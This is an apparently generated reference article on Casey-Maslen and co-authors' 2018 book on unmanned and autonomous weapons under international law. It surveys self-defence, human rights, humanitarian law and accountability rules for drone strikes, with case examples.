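# "Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law" by Stuart Casey-Maslen and co-authors

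## The book, its authors and the bodies of law it applies

*Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* is a book in which Stuart Casey-Maslen, Nathalie Weizmann, Maziar Homayounnejad and Hilary Stauffer analyse the law on armed machines with no person on board. These are mainly the drones that several states use to kill suspected militants, but also include weapons whose software picks the target. The book covers the law on making, supplying and using such weapons, and who is responsible for an unlawful strike. Brill published the 255-page book on 16 August 2018 under the Brill Nijhoff imprint, as volume 53 of its International Humanitarian Law Series.

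By then armed drones were not new. The United States had probably first fired missiles from them during the invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001, and by early 2012 the Pentagon reportedly had about 7,500 drones, armed and unarmed, or roughly a third of all US military aircraft, as Casey-Maslen noted in *Pandora's box?* (2012). Heyns, Akande and colleagues, in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, cite a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count that US drones killed at least 2,300 people in Pakistan alone between 2004 and 2014, of whom 420 were known civilians. Britain, Israel and NATO had also used drones abroad, and Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria had used them on their own territory.

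### The four authors and their chapters

Casey-Maslen, who wrote most of the book, was then an honorary professor of law at the University of Pretoria. He specialises in the use of force and holds a master's in forensic ballistics as well as his law degrees. Homayounnejad was a doctoral student at King's College London, working on new weapons and the law of targeting. Weizmann and Stauffer were lawyers at the UN's humanitarian coordination office in New York. Weizmann had earlier been a legal adviser for seven years to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Stauffer had been deputy director of the team covering Guantanamo and drone strikes at Reprieve, a British charity that in 2012 helped bring a legal action against the British foreign secretary over a strike in Pakistan.

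The contents list, as the library record for Casey-Maslen and colleagues gives it, has eight chapters:

| | Chapter | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Development, use, and transfer of unmanned weapons systems: introduction | Casey-Maslen |
| 2 | Legality of use of armed unmanned systems in law enforcement | Casey-Maslen |
| 3 | Armed unmanned weapons systems under *jus ad bellum* | Casey-Maslen |
| 4 | Armed drones and the law of armed conflict | Weizmann |
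| 5 | Ensuring fully autonomous weapons systems comply with the rule of distinction in attack | Homayounnejad |
| 6 | Unmanned weapons systems and the right to life | Casey-Maslen |
| 7 | Corporate liability: an alternative path to accountability? | Stauffer |
| 8 | Autonomous weapons systems and international criminal law | Casey-Maslen |

Judging by their titles, the chapters on police work, force between states and the right to life treat unmanned weapons as one group. On the rules for fighting a war, Weizmann covers drones and Homayounnejad covers autonomous weapons. Homayounnejad's title mentions only one of those rules, distinction, which forbids aiming attacks at civilians. The criminal-law chapter covers only autonomous weapons. A plausible reason for this division is that whether a person or a machine decides to fire matters a great deal for telling fighters from civilians and for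 finding someone to prosecute, but doesn't affect whether a foreign government agreed to a strike on its soil.

This report's account of what the book covers is based on the book's contents list and the publisher's description. The legal arguments come from other writings, some by the same authors and some by other lawyers and institutions. They are not necessarily the conclusions of the 2018 book, even where the authors are the same, because an author can change position in six years.

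Those other writings show where the book came from. Casey-Maslen wrote *Pandora's box?* for the International Review of the Red Cross while he was head of research at the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law and human rights. The article covers the law on force between states, the law of armed conflict and human rights law in turn. He concluded that a drone strike may be able to satisfy the rules on the battlefield but will often violate human rights elsewhere. He ended by asking who is criminally responsible if a strike is unlawful, whether the operator, the spotter on the ground, the paid informant or the lawyer who approved it, and whether it is the manufacturer or the programmer if the drone chose its own target. He left these questions unanswered and admitted to having "far more questions than answers". Two of the book's eight chapters, on companies and on international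 criminal law, deal with this kind of accountability.

A much larger volume, *Weapons Under International Human Rights Law* (2014), came in between. Roy's notice lists nineteen chapters over 679 pages, with Casey-Maslen as editor and as author or co-author of seven, including *The use of armed drones* (2014). The volume started from human rights law as a framework for judging any weapon in peace or war. Other contributors wrote about arms transfers and the duties of multinational companies, which the 2018 book also covers. Weizmann had also worked on some of the 2018 book's subjects. In November 2014, Weizmann and Milena Costas Trascasas wrote a briefing for a research project described on the Geneva Academy's page *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*. The briefing examined autonomous weapons under the law on force between states, the law on policing and the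 law of armed conflict.

### A drone with an operator, and a weapon without one

An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries weapons and is operated remotely, sometimes from thousands of miles away. The operator watches a live video feed and decides when to fire. The drone is only a platform, usually for Hellfire missiles. Casey-Maslen argued in 2012 that there may be little practical difference on a battlefield between using a drone and sending a cruise missile or a bomber.

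A fully autonomous weapons system is a weapon whose software determines whom or what to target and when to fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) explains how such a weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and it applies force when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. That person therefore cannot know beforehand which object or human being it will hit, or exactly when and where. By this account, a drone that flies itself but needs a person to choose the target is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a program that recommends targets to a commander.

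"Unmanned weapons system" covers both, along with their counterparts on land and at sea. One good reason to study them together is that neither puts a crew at risk, which makes it easier for a government to send one across a border. Another is that militaries have been automating more of what a drone does, so the second weapon can develop from the first. In 2012 Casey-Maslen already considered fully autonomous drones "of even greater concern" than the ones then flying.

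The legal argument changes when a weapon has no operator. Heyns and colleagues report broad agreement that drones are not illegal weapons in themselves, but no such agreement on lethal autonomous robots. So lawyers mostly argue about how states use drones, while for autonomous weapons they also argue about whether any state may use them at all.

That second argument is harder to follow because people disagree about what "autonomous" means. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find that there is still no broadly agreed definition after more than a decade of UN talks. What they call the standard view, which the US Department of Defense and the ICRC share, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Landmines and some missile interceptors meet this definition, so on this view autonomous weapons have existed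 for decades. Other definitions are much narrower. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose its definition for political reasons. They also criticise the wording that a UN expert group agreed in 2026, which covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that causes loss of life. They point out that debris from an intercepted missile can kill people, so the wording also covers weapons that engage only objects.

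The publisher's description of the book refers to computer algorithms that decide whom or what to target. Read literally, that excludes the simple landmine, which the ICRC counts as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. The definition matters because it can determine whether the claim that autonomous weapons cannot obey the law is plausible or plainly false. Governments will now have to choose a definition, since 128 states have agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

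### What each body of law asks of a strike

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may use force in or against another state. The UN Charter generally prohibits such force, but a state may use it with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorization, or in self-defence against an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force. For a drone strike, this law determines whether the attacking state was entitled to use force on the other state's territory. It governs the relation between the two states and has little to do with the people the strike hits.

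International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. Its rules cover whether the person or object attacked was a lawful target and whether the attacker took enough care to spare civilians. It applies only where an armed conflict exists, and Heyns and colleagues, in written evidence to the British Parliament, thought it very unlikely that individual drone strikes could amount to a conflict on their own. Usually, the strike must be part of an existing conflict for this law to apply.

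International human rights law sets out the duties that states owe to individuals, in wartime as well as in peace. It prohibits a state from taking a life arbitrarily in a strike. The law of law enforcement draws mainly on human rights law and governs force by police, or by soldiers doing police work. Under it, officers may kill a person only if they have to do so at that moment to protect somebody's life. The book gives policing and the right to life a chapter each, although the two overlap a good deal.

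The remaining rules concern responsibility and supply. International criminal law governs whether a court can convict a particular person for the strike. National civil and criminal law govern similar questions in domestic courts, where a company may also be the defendant. Rules on arms transfers apply long before anyone fires the weapon, because they govern whether a state may supply it at all.

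A strike must satisfy every one of these bodies of law that applies to it. Suppose a state sends a drone over a neighbouring country and kills a man whom its intelligence service suspects of planning bombings, while he is driving home alone. The neighbour's government had agreed to the operation, so the strike does not breach *jus ad bellum*. But there is no armed conflict between the attacking state and the man's group, so humanitarian law, which permits killing in more circumstances, does not apply, and the strike must be judged under human rights law. Under that law it is an unlawful killing, because the man threatened nobody at that moment and the local police could have stopped his car.

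If the man instead commands fighters in an ongoing conflict, humanitarian law would probably allow the attack, since he is a lawful target and nobody else is near him. But if the neighbour's government did not consent, the attacking state has still used force illegally against its neighbour unless it can show that it acted in self-defence.

Heyns and colleagues argue that satisfying one body of law does not make up for violating another. The neighbour's government can consent to foreign force on its territory, but the right to life belongs to the man in the car, so his government cannot waive it. They also cite the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, which holds that self-defence does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law or of those human rights that states may never suspend.

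The tests overlap in wartime. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the right to life continues in armed conflict, but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. If so, a strike that satisfies humanitarian law will generally also satisfy the main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the human rights test adds little. Heyns and colleagues accept roughly that position for the Covenant. Casey-Maslen went further in 2012, siding with writers who think human rights law can add its own requirements, so that a killing might comply with humanitarian law and still be arbitrary. The disagreement makes no difference in the first version of the invented case, because there was no armed conflict.

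### "Necessary" and "proportionate"

Lawyers use the words "necessity" and "proportionality" in all three main bodies of law, but with different meanings. Casey-Maslen warns that the human rights sense is "markedly different" from the others.

| Body of law | Necessity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| *Jus ad bellum*, in self-defence | The state had no means of halting the attack other than armed force | The force goes no further than halting and repelling the attack requires |
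| International humanitarian law | The force serves a legitimate military purpose | The expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
| International human rights law | Neither capture nor any non-lethal means would have removed the threat | The killing protected life |

If the hypothetical car also carries two civilian passengers, humanitarian law requires a commander to weigh their likely deaths against the military value of killing the driver. The strike may be proportionate if that value is high enough, and the driver's own life is not weighed. Under human rights law his life counts too, and the first question is whether he was about to kill someone. Casey-Maslen relies on a 2010 study by Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who took the view that outside armed conflict the passengers' deaths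 would be unlawful however important the driver was as a target. Under the law of self-defence, the main question is whether the strike helped the state that launched it to stop an armed attack on itself, rather than how many people were in the car.

Governments have sometimes mixed the vocabularies of these bodies of law. In March 2012 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, said that the United States could lawfully kill a US citizen abroad who was a senior al-Qaeda leader and posed an imminent threat, if capture was not feasible and the operation followed the principles of the law of war. The conditions on imminence and capture come from the law on policing. Casey-Maslen objected that Holder seemed to be combining that law with the law of armed conflict without first establishing that the strikes belonged to an armed conflict.

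## Strikes across borders and outside armed conflict

In the book, Casey-Maslen's chapters on force between states, law enforcement and the right to life cover strikes on foreign soil, often outside armed conflict, like the hypothetical strike on the man in the car. He had addressed the same three subjects in 2012, and other lawyers have since disagreed with him on some of the most important points.

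### Consent, the Security Council and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against each other. It does not apply when Nigeria or Pakistan fires a missile from a drone inside its own borders.

Heyns, Akande, Hill-Cawthorne and colleagues (2016), in *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones*, explain what counts as consent from the host state. Normally only the highest authorities of the central government can give it, not a provincial governor or an intelligence agency. They must give it freely and before the strike. They may keep it secret, but both governments must be clear about what it covers. A strike that goes beyond those terms, or comes after the host has withdrawn its consent, is unlawful unless the attacking state has another justification.

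Pakistan's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a state has consented to strikes. In January 2012 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the US strikes illegal and a violation of sovereignty, although Casey-Maslen notes that Pakistani intelligence was reportedly helping with them. That help alone would not amount to consent under the rules above, but a prime minister could have agreed to the strikes in private. Heyns and colleagues think Pakistan did consent and later withdrew its consent. Yemen and Somalia had not withdrawn theirs, but their governments may have had too little authority to give valid consent.

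The Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011 under Chapter VII of the Charter, and a drone strike there hit the convoy carrying Muammar Gaddafi out of Sirte. Most states that send drones abroad without consent have no such authorisation and rely on self-defence.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice measured an armed attack by its scale and effects. Neither a "mere frontier incident" nor supplying weapons to another country's rebels qualifies.

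The classic statement of when a state may act in self-defence comes from a dispute over a ship, the *Caroline*. British forces had killed US citizens who were carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1842 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British that the necessity of self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Lawyers now apply this test mainly to attacks that have not happened yet. Heyns and colleagues accept, as the British government does, that a state may use force first to stop an imminent attack, though they acknowledge that some states and writers reject even this. Heyns and colleagues rule out force against a threat that might arise later.

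The response must also be necessary and proportionate. It may use more force than the attacker did if stopping the attack requires it. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, however, the International Court of Justice held that a large US naval operation against Iran in 1988 was not a proportionate response to the mining of a single warship, which was severely damaged but lost no crew. Casey-Maslen reads the ruling as an indirect answer to those who think force is proportionate whenever it works.

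According to Heyns and colleagues, a state's right to use force in self-defence also ends once the group it is fighting no longer poses an immediate or imminent threat, even if the group has not been destroyed. This condition is hard to meet in a drone campaign that lasts ten years, as the American one in Pakistan did, because the government would have to show that the threat was still imminent in the tenth year.

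Finally, a state acting in self-defence must report to the Security Council immediately. Casey-Maslen thought that a drone strike without a report would apparently be unlawful, and in 2012 he knew of no state that had filed such a report. Heyns and colleagues argue instead that a missing report does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, but suggests that the state was not convinced by its own argument. They seem to be right, because the International Court of Justice treated a missing report in much the same way in 1986. They add that a state must report again when it extends its strikes to a new country, which would be a problem for governments that cite one old letter for many operations.

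### Whether one strike is an armed attack

A missile strike that kills three people in another state is a use of force, and without consent or another justification it breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. If the strike is also an armed attack, the state it hits has a right to fight back. Casey-Maslen expected some lawyers to argue that a single, very limited strike is not an armed attack, but he thought there was "a strong argument" that it is.

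He offered two arguments. First, the UN General Assembly defined aggression in Resolution 3314 of 1974, and its list of examples includes bombardment and "the use of any weapons" by one state against another's territory. The list sets no minimum number of deaths. Second, the Security Council condemned a 1988 raid in Tunis as aggression, after nine Israeli commandos shot a military strategist of the Palestine Liberation Organization in his home. It did so in Resolution 611, by fourteen votes with the United States abstaining. If a raid to kill one man was aggression, it is hard to see why a missile strike on his home would not be.

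The argument is stronger for aggression than for armed attack, which are separate terms in the Charter. Resolution 3314 also allows the Security Council to decide that an incident was too minor to count as aggression. The Council is a political body, and its vote on Tunis did not settle what Article 51 means. However, the *Nicaragua* judgment excluded frontier incidents, and a planned killing deep inside another country is not much like a skirmish between border guards. The claim is therefore plausible, but a government that relied on it to strike back at the drone's home base would be taking legal and military risks.

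### Self-defence against armed groups

Casey-Maslen argued that a state launching a drone strike without the host state's consent can claim self-defence only if the force used or threatened against it amounts to an armed attack. The threat of an isolated, more limited terrorist attack would not be enough. He said this was "arguably" the law and that the exact threshold remained uncertain. He saw large implications for Israel's strikes on Palestinian territory. Alston had taken a similar view in 2010, writing that a group acting without any state behind it would only very rarely be able to mount an attack grave enough to justify force abroad.

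The claim that a small terrorist attack is not an armed attack is hard to reconcile with the claim that a single missile strike by a state can be one. If a missile that kills a few people is an armed attack when a state fires it, a bomb that kills a few dozen ought to be one when a group plants it. The *Nicaragua* judgment points towards equal treatment, since its test was whether an operation by armed bands would have been an armed attack if regular troops had carried it out, but that test concerned bands sent by a state. A defender of both claims could say that a state's missile violates another state's territory in a way that a criminal's bomb does not. But then the terrorist attack is excluded because of who carried it out, rather than because of its small scale.

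This reflects an older dispute about whether a group can commit an armed attack if no state is responsible for it. The International Court suggested in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory that self-defence applies only to attacks by states. Casey-Maslen thought the opinion was less restrictive, because the Court stressed that the threat came from territory Israel itself controlled. The Court avoided the question the next year in a case between Congo and Uganda. Judge Kooijmans, writing separately, would have allowed self-defence against irregular forces if their attack was grave enough.

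The wider view rests mostly on what states have done since 11 September 2001. The Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in two resolutions after the attacks, and nearly every government supported the American and British response in Afghanistan. Heyns and colleagues conclude from this and many later operations that the law appears to have changed so that states may now defend themselves against a group whose acts no state is responsible for. But they consider force necessary only if the host state is unable or unwilling to stop the attacks, and the state planning to strike may first have to ask the host state to act or to give permission. They treat this condition as part of the old requirement of necessity, not as a new right.

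The US government has claimed broader legal authority, which Holder said in his 2012 speech was "not limited to the battlefields in Afghanistan". Casey-Maslen asked what Holder meant by an "imminent" threat, and whether the limits in the speech protected only US citizens, since many of the people killed in Pakistan were mid-level or low-level fighters. The question about imminence is fair. A man who spends a year planning attacks is dangerous throughout that year, but Webster's test requires a threat that leaves no moment for deliberation, and officials who list a target and discuss him at a meeting have had time to deliberate.

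Heyns and colleagues have the stronger case that attacks by armed groups can trigger the right of self-defence, because so many states have acted on that view and few lawyers now expect them to stop. This does not make every American strike lawful, since the state must still show a grave or imminent attack and must show necessity separately for each country it enters.

### The police standard for killing

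If the strike meets all these requirements but is not part of an armed conflict, the killing must still meet roughly the standard that applies to a police officer with a gun.

The usual statement of that standard is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. Principle 9 has two levels. Officers may fire to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few similar situations, if less extreme means are insufficient. They may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Casey-Maslen criticizes the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and several leading writers for conflating the two levels. A drone strike on a person, such as a Hellfire missile fired at a car, is intended to kill, so it always has to meet the stricter level.

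Not every country follows the Principles. The US Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may use deadly force to stop a suspect escaping if they have probable cause to believe that the person threatens serious physical harm and, where feasible, give a warning. This standard is looser than the Principles because the danger need not be immediate. The Principles are also not a treaty. The General Assembly invited governments to respect them, and Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, still called for a concerted effort to bring national police laws into line with international standards.

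British policy on suicide bombers shows what can satisfy the strict level. Officers may shoot a suspected bomber in the head, on the reasoning that a bomber who is still conscious can set off the device. Casey-Maslen accepts this because the threat is deadly and immediate. But in July 2005, London police applied the policy to Jean Charles de Menezes, an unarmed man they had mistaken for a bomber while they had him under surveillance, and shot him seven times at point-blank range. Identifying a person from a video feed thousands of miles away is unlikely to be more reliable than the surveillance in that case.

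The right to life also applies to how a state plans an operation. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had violated this right when British soldiers killed members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar, because the authorities could have arrested them on arrival. A state that passes up a chance to arrest suspects cannot then use the resulting emergency to justify killing them.

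Several features of drone strikes make this standard hard to meet. A drone cannot arrest anyone and can hardly accept a surrender. Its missile may also kill people next to the target. Officials have often chosen the target well in advance. In 2012 *The New York Times* described meetings, known as "Terror Tuesdays", at which President Obama went through charts of suspects with photographs and short biographies. Casey-Maslen cites Alston's conclusion that a targeted drone killing outside armed conflict is "almost never likely to be legal".

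The first known strike of this kind came in November 2002, when a CIA drone destroyed a jeep in northern Yemen and killed six alleged al-Qaeda members, including Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, the suspected planner of the bombing of the US warship *Cole* two years earlier. The legal scholar Noam Lubell considered the killing a violation of the right to life. Al-Harithi may well have been planning another attack, but, as Heyns and colleagues insist, past involvement in attacks does not justify a strike without evidence of a specific and immediate attack. A drone strike would probably be lawful under this standard if a man were driving a truck bomb towards a crowded market and no police were within reach, but very few of the strikes that governments have publicly defended resemble this case.

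Under the law of self-defence, "imminent" therefore means that an armed attack on the state is about to happen, while under human rights law it means that the particular person targeted is about to kill. Heyns and colleagues point out that a state relying on anticipatory self-defence outside armed conflict must prove both. An intelligence service might have excellent evidence that a group will attack next week and still have no legal ground for killing the group's bomb-maker while he is asleep.

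### The right to life across a border

Applying human rights law to a drone strike abroad assumes that a state owes a duty to the foreigner it kills, and governments have disputed that. Most human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction". That plainly includes people in its own territory, in territory it controls abroad or in its custody, but a person targeted by a drone elsewhere is in none of these positions.

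The cases conflict on whether a state's human rights obligations protect people it kills from the air outside its territory. In *Bankovic*, the European Court of Human Rights held that people killed in NATO's bombing of a Serbian broadcasting station were outside the jurisdiction of the states that carried it out. The Court has since narrowed that ruling. In *Alejandre*, the Inter-American Commission found that Cuba violated the right to life when its military aircraft shot down two private planes in international airspace. Heyns and colleagues favour legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that the duty not to kill arbitrarily has no territorial limit, while the more demanding duty to protect people from others applies only where a state has jurisdiction. They think the first duty already applies everywhere under customary law. It would be odd if a state could lawfully kill someone from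 the air when it could not lawfully kill the same person in custody.

A government that lets another state carry out strikes on its territory must still protect the people there as far as it can. It is harder to say what duties a third state has if it only provides a base.

On 15 July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in a US drone strike in 2012. The United States passes data for its drones through a satellite station at its air base in Ramstein, and the men wanted the German government to do more to ensure that the base was not used for unlawful strikes. The Court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's strikes, but only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating the law that protects life.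 The Court did not find such a risk, and it gave considerable weight to the German government's view that the American legal position was defensible.

The judgment goes further in principle than the older cases, because Germany neither fired the missile nor controlled any part of Yemen, but the two men gained nothing from it in practice. The Court looked mainly at how the United States distinguished fighters from civilians in Yemen's armed conflict. A practice of killing people who posed no immediate threat would have been much harder to defend if the Court had applied the police standard. If a court asks only whether a legal view is defensible, not whether it is correct, disagreements among lawyers over self-defence and armed conflict favour the state doing the killing.

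### Autonomous weapons in police work

A drone operator could at least apply the police standard by watching the man in the truck and deciding that nothing else will stop him. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that police forces as well as armies will use autonomous weapons, so it now matters whether software could do the same.

Heyns had raised the matter at the UN years earlier, when he asked the General Assembly whether remote-controlled weapons should be as readily lawful in policing as in war, and who would be responsible if things went wrong with the officer less personally involved (Common Dreams, 2014). Heyns (2016) later concluded in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He thought the case against them was stronger there than in war, because police have a duty to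 protect the public and make more personal judgments about force. He did not object to machines that help an officer who stays in control, although he would hold that officer to a higher standard.

The legal difficulty comes from the target profile that determines when such a weapon fires. A profile can describe a class of people, such as men carrying rifles in a certain area. The law of war sometimes allows attacks on that basis, because soldiers can be targeted for being soldiers. Human rights law does not, because the use of force must be justified by the threat a particular person poses at that moment. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a Geneva Academy briefing, discusses this as a duty to "individuate" the use of force, or justify it for each person it is used against.

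In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to laws that require judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because nobody then considers the individual case. Like a legislature that passes such a law, the programmer of an autonomous weapon decides in advance about people and situations he or she has never seen.

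A supporter of the technology could argue, with some justification, that software will get better at reading situations. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could spare civilians in some circumstances because they feel neither fear nor anger. A robot can also wait until someone shoots at it. This argument is stronger in policing than on the battlefield, because officers often shoot to protect themselves and a robot has no life to protect. But it supports sending a robot that holds its fire or carries a shield, and does little to show that the robot should decide to kill.

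Heyns also argues that machines should not choose targets, even if they come to do it better than people and save many lives. In his view, a person whom an algorithm selects for death becomes an object to be destroyed. That person cannot appeal to anyone's humanity, and nobody is there who might decide not to fire even though the law allows it. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a crippled American bomber to safety when he could have shot it down.

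This argument has weaknesses, some of which Heyns recognizes. The two main treaties he discusses, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention, do not state a general right to dignity, so he relies largely on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which does. He admits that most people killed by modern weapons have no real chance to plead with anybody. Someone shelled from ten miles away has no more chance of mercy than someone targeted by an algorithm. And if the machine really did kill fewer bystanders, those who died because a government refused to use it would also have had a right to life. Heyns replies, correctly, that restrictions on force are not simply a numbers game, but the additional deaths would still matter.

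But he was writing about war, and this weakness is much smaller in police work. A suspect facing an officer can usually put down the knife or talk, and the law requires the officer to give the suspect a chance to do so where possible. The legal standard for policing therefore already includes the appeal to someone's humanity, whatever one thinks of dignity as a separate right. A machine that could recognise a surrender every time would meet part of the objection, but it would still apply to one person a decision that somebody else had made about a category, which the police standard forbids.

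## Drones and autonomous weapons in armed conflict

In an armed conflict, unlike in police work, an enemy infantryman is a lawful target even while he is eating breakfast. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends largely on whether there is an armed conflict and who counts as a fighter in it. Weizmann's and Homayounnejad's chapters cover the law that applies in armed conflict. Five years before the book came out, Weizmann's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and International Law* explained how the ordinary rules of war apply to drones, without commenting on any particular strike.

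### When an armed conflict exists

An international armed conflict is between states. A non-international conflict involves at least one organised armed group, fighting either a state or another group, and the violence must reach a certain intensity. Courts look at how long the fighting has lasted, what weapons the sides use, and whether the group has commanders who can give orders and enforce them. Riots and isolated bombings do not qualify. Once a conflict exists, humanitarian law binds all parties equally, whoever started it.

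Drones make it harder to classify conflicts because they can follow fighters far from the fighting. Weizmann describes conflicts that spill over into a neighbouring state, and others in which foreign forces help a government fight rebels on its own territory. Some lawyers go further and see a single conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda that extends across many countries. The ICRC instead classifies each situation separately, and has treated various acts of terrorism as outside any armed conflict.

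The disagreement matters most for a fighter who leaves the war zone. Suppose a rebel commander moves to a country that has no part in the conflict and directs attacks from a flat there. On one view, the law of armed conflict still applies to him, so his enemy could kill him with a missile and the deaths of some neighbours could be lawful as incidental harm. The ICRC thinks it does not, so the police standard applies. (Whether the attacking state may enter that country's airspace is a separate matter.) The ICRC's view seems better, because otherwise the neighbours would lose much of their legal protection when he moved in, although nobody is fighting in their country. The drawback is that he is harder to reach than his own men, especially if the local government will not arrest him.

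### Who and what may be attacked

In an international conflict, members of the enemy's armed forces are lawful targets. In a non-international conflict, the state's soldiers are lawful targets, and so are those members of the armed group whose continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. Everyone else is a civilian. Under this test, which the ICRC favours, someone who only keeps the group's accounts is a civilian. The United States uses a broader test, under which belonging to the group can be enough to make someone a lawful target.

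Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Weizmann gives three conditions, all of which the act must meet:

- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its design is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

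Direct participation in hostilities includes preparing for the act, travelling to it and returning from it. A farmer who plants a roadside bomb may therefore be targeted while he carries it there, buries it and walks home. A drone crew that recognises him in his field the next morning may not fire at him unless he has a continuous combat function.

Intent can matter as much as conduct. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own profit but loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the other side, although the theft would look the same on video in both cases.

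Fighters are also protected once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are prisoners, are clearly surrendering, or are helpless from wounds or sickness. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that the treaty covers anyone whom an attacker *should* recognise as *hors de combat*. An attacker's belief that the person was still in the fight is therefore no defence if the signs were plain.

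An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but a hotel meets it only in some circumstances, such as when troops are sleeping there.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions for a drone

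The rule of distinction limits attacks to military targets. Drones ought to help attackers comply, since their video and infrared cameras can watch one place for hours. Weizmann adds that a drone's pilot and weapons operator, supported by analysts, may suffer less from information overload than the lone pilot of a fighter-bomber. But height and distance reduce the detail that the sensors can capture, and a crew may mistake ordinary activity for military activity. Weizmann found no evidence among drone crews for critics' claim that distance makes operators more willing to abuse their power.

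States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, collects their standards. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. The current US manual adds that being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. Instead of a fixed threshold, Sari would let the required certainty vary with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. Commanders probably reason this way already, but it gives the least protection to a civilian who looks like a valuable target.

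If civilians are near a lawful target, the commander must also weigh the harm to them against the military advantage. This includes any harm the attacker could foresee, which according to the ICRC covers indirect harm, such as the later effects of damaging a city's infrastructure. A drone crew can count the people in a courtyard better than an artillery officer can. But the camera does not help determine how many bystander deaths would be justified to kill an enemy commander, and no formula exists for that judgment.

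The rules on precautions require constant care to spare civilians. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose weapons, timing and angle of attack to reduce civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

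A drone changes what is practicable, because its operator can wait until a car has left the market, which a patrol under fire cannot do. Weizmann writes that a party must use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information, and must seek more if in doubt. An army with a drone overhead therefore has fewer excuses for a mistake than one without. Weizmann also thinks that drones may sometimes be preferable under humanitarian law, if they let operators take more care over when, where and how precisely they strike.

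### The February 2010 strike in Afghanistan

On 21 February 2010, US special forces were operating with Afghan troops in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. The crew of a Predator drone, at an air force base in Nevada, followed three vehicles for more than three hours because they suspected that the people inside were insurgents on their way to attack the soldiers. US helicopters then destroyed the vehicles, which were carrying men, women and children, and killed 23 civilians.

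The commander on the ground relied on information from the drone's crew when he approved the strike, but the drone itself did not fire. Most military drones work in this supporting role.

The video feed made nearly every precaution possible. The vehicles were about twelve kilometres from the soldiers, so there was time to keep watching or to have someone stop them on the road. Analysts in Florida who were watching the same video reported children, which should have raised enough doubt to require more information before anyone fired. But the crew played down the report, and the commander heard about adolescents and men of military age. The army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that it had deprived the commander of vital information. He also blamed command posts that failed to analyse the information they received.

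The duty to verify requires only what is feasible, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. In this case, though, someone on the American side had already seen the children, and passing on an accurate description was plainly feasible. Weizmann says verification depends on gathering, assessing and rapidly circulating information. The cameras gathered the information well enough, but the American side failed to assess and circulate it properly. Proportionality could not have justified the strike either, because the vehicles contained no military objective to weigh the deaths against.

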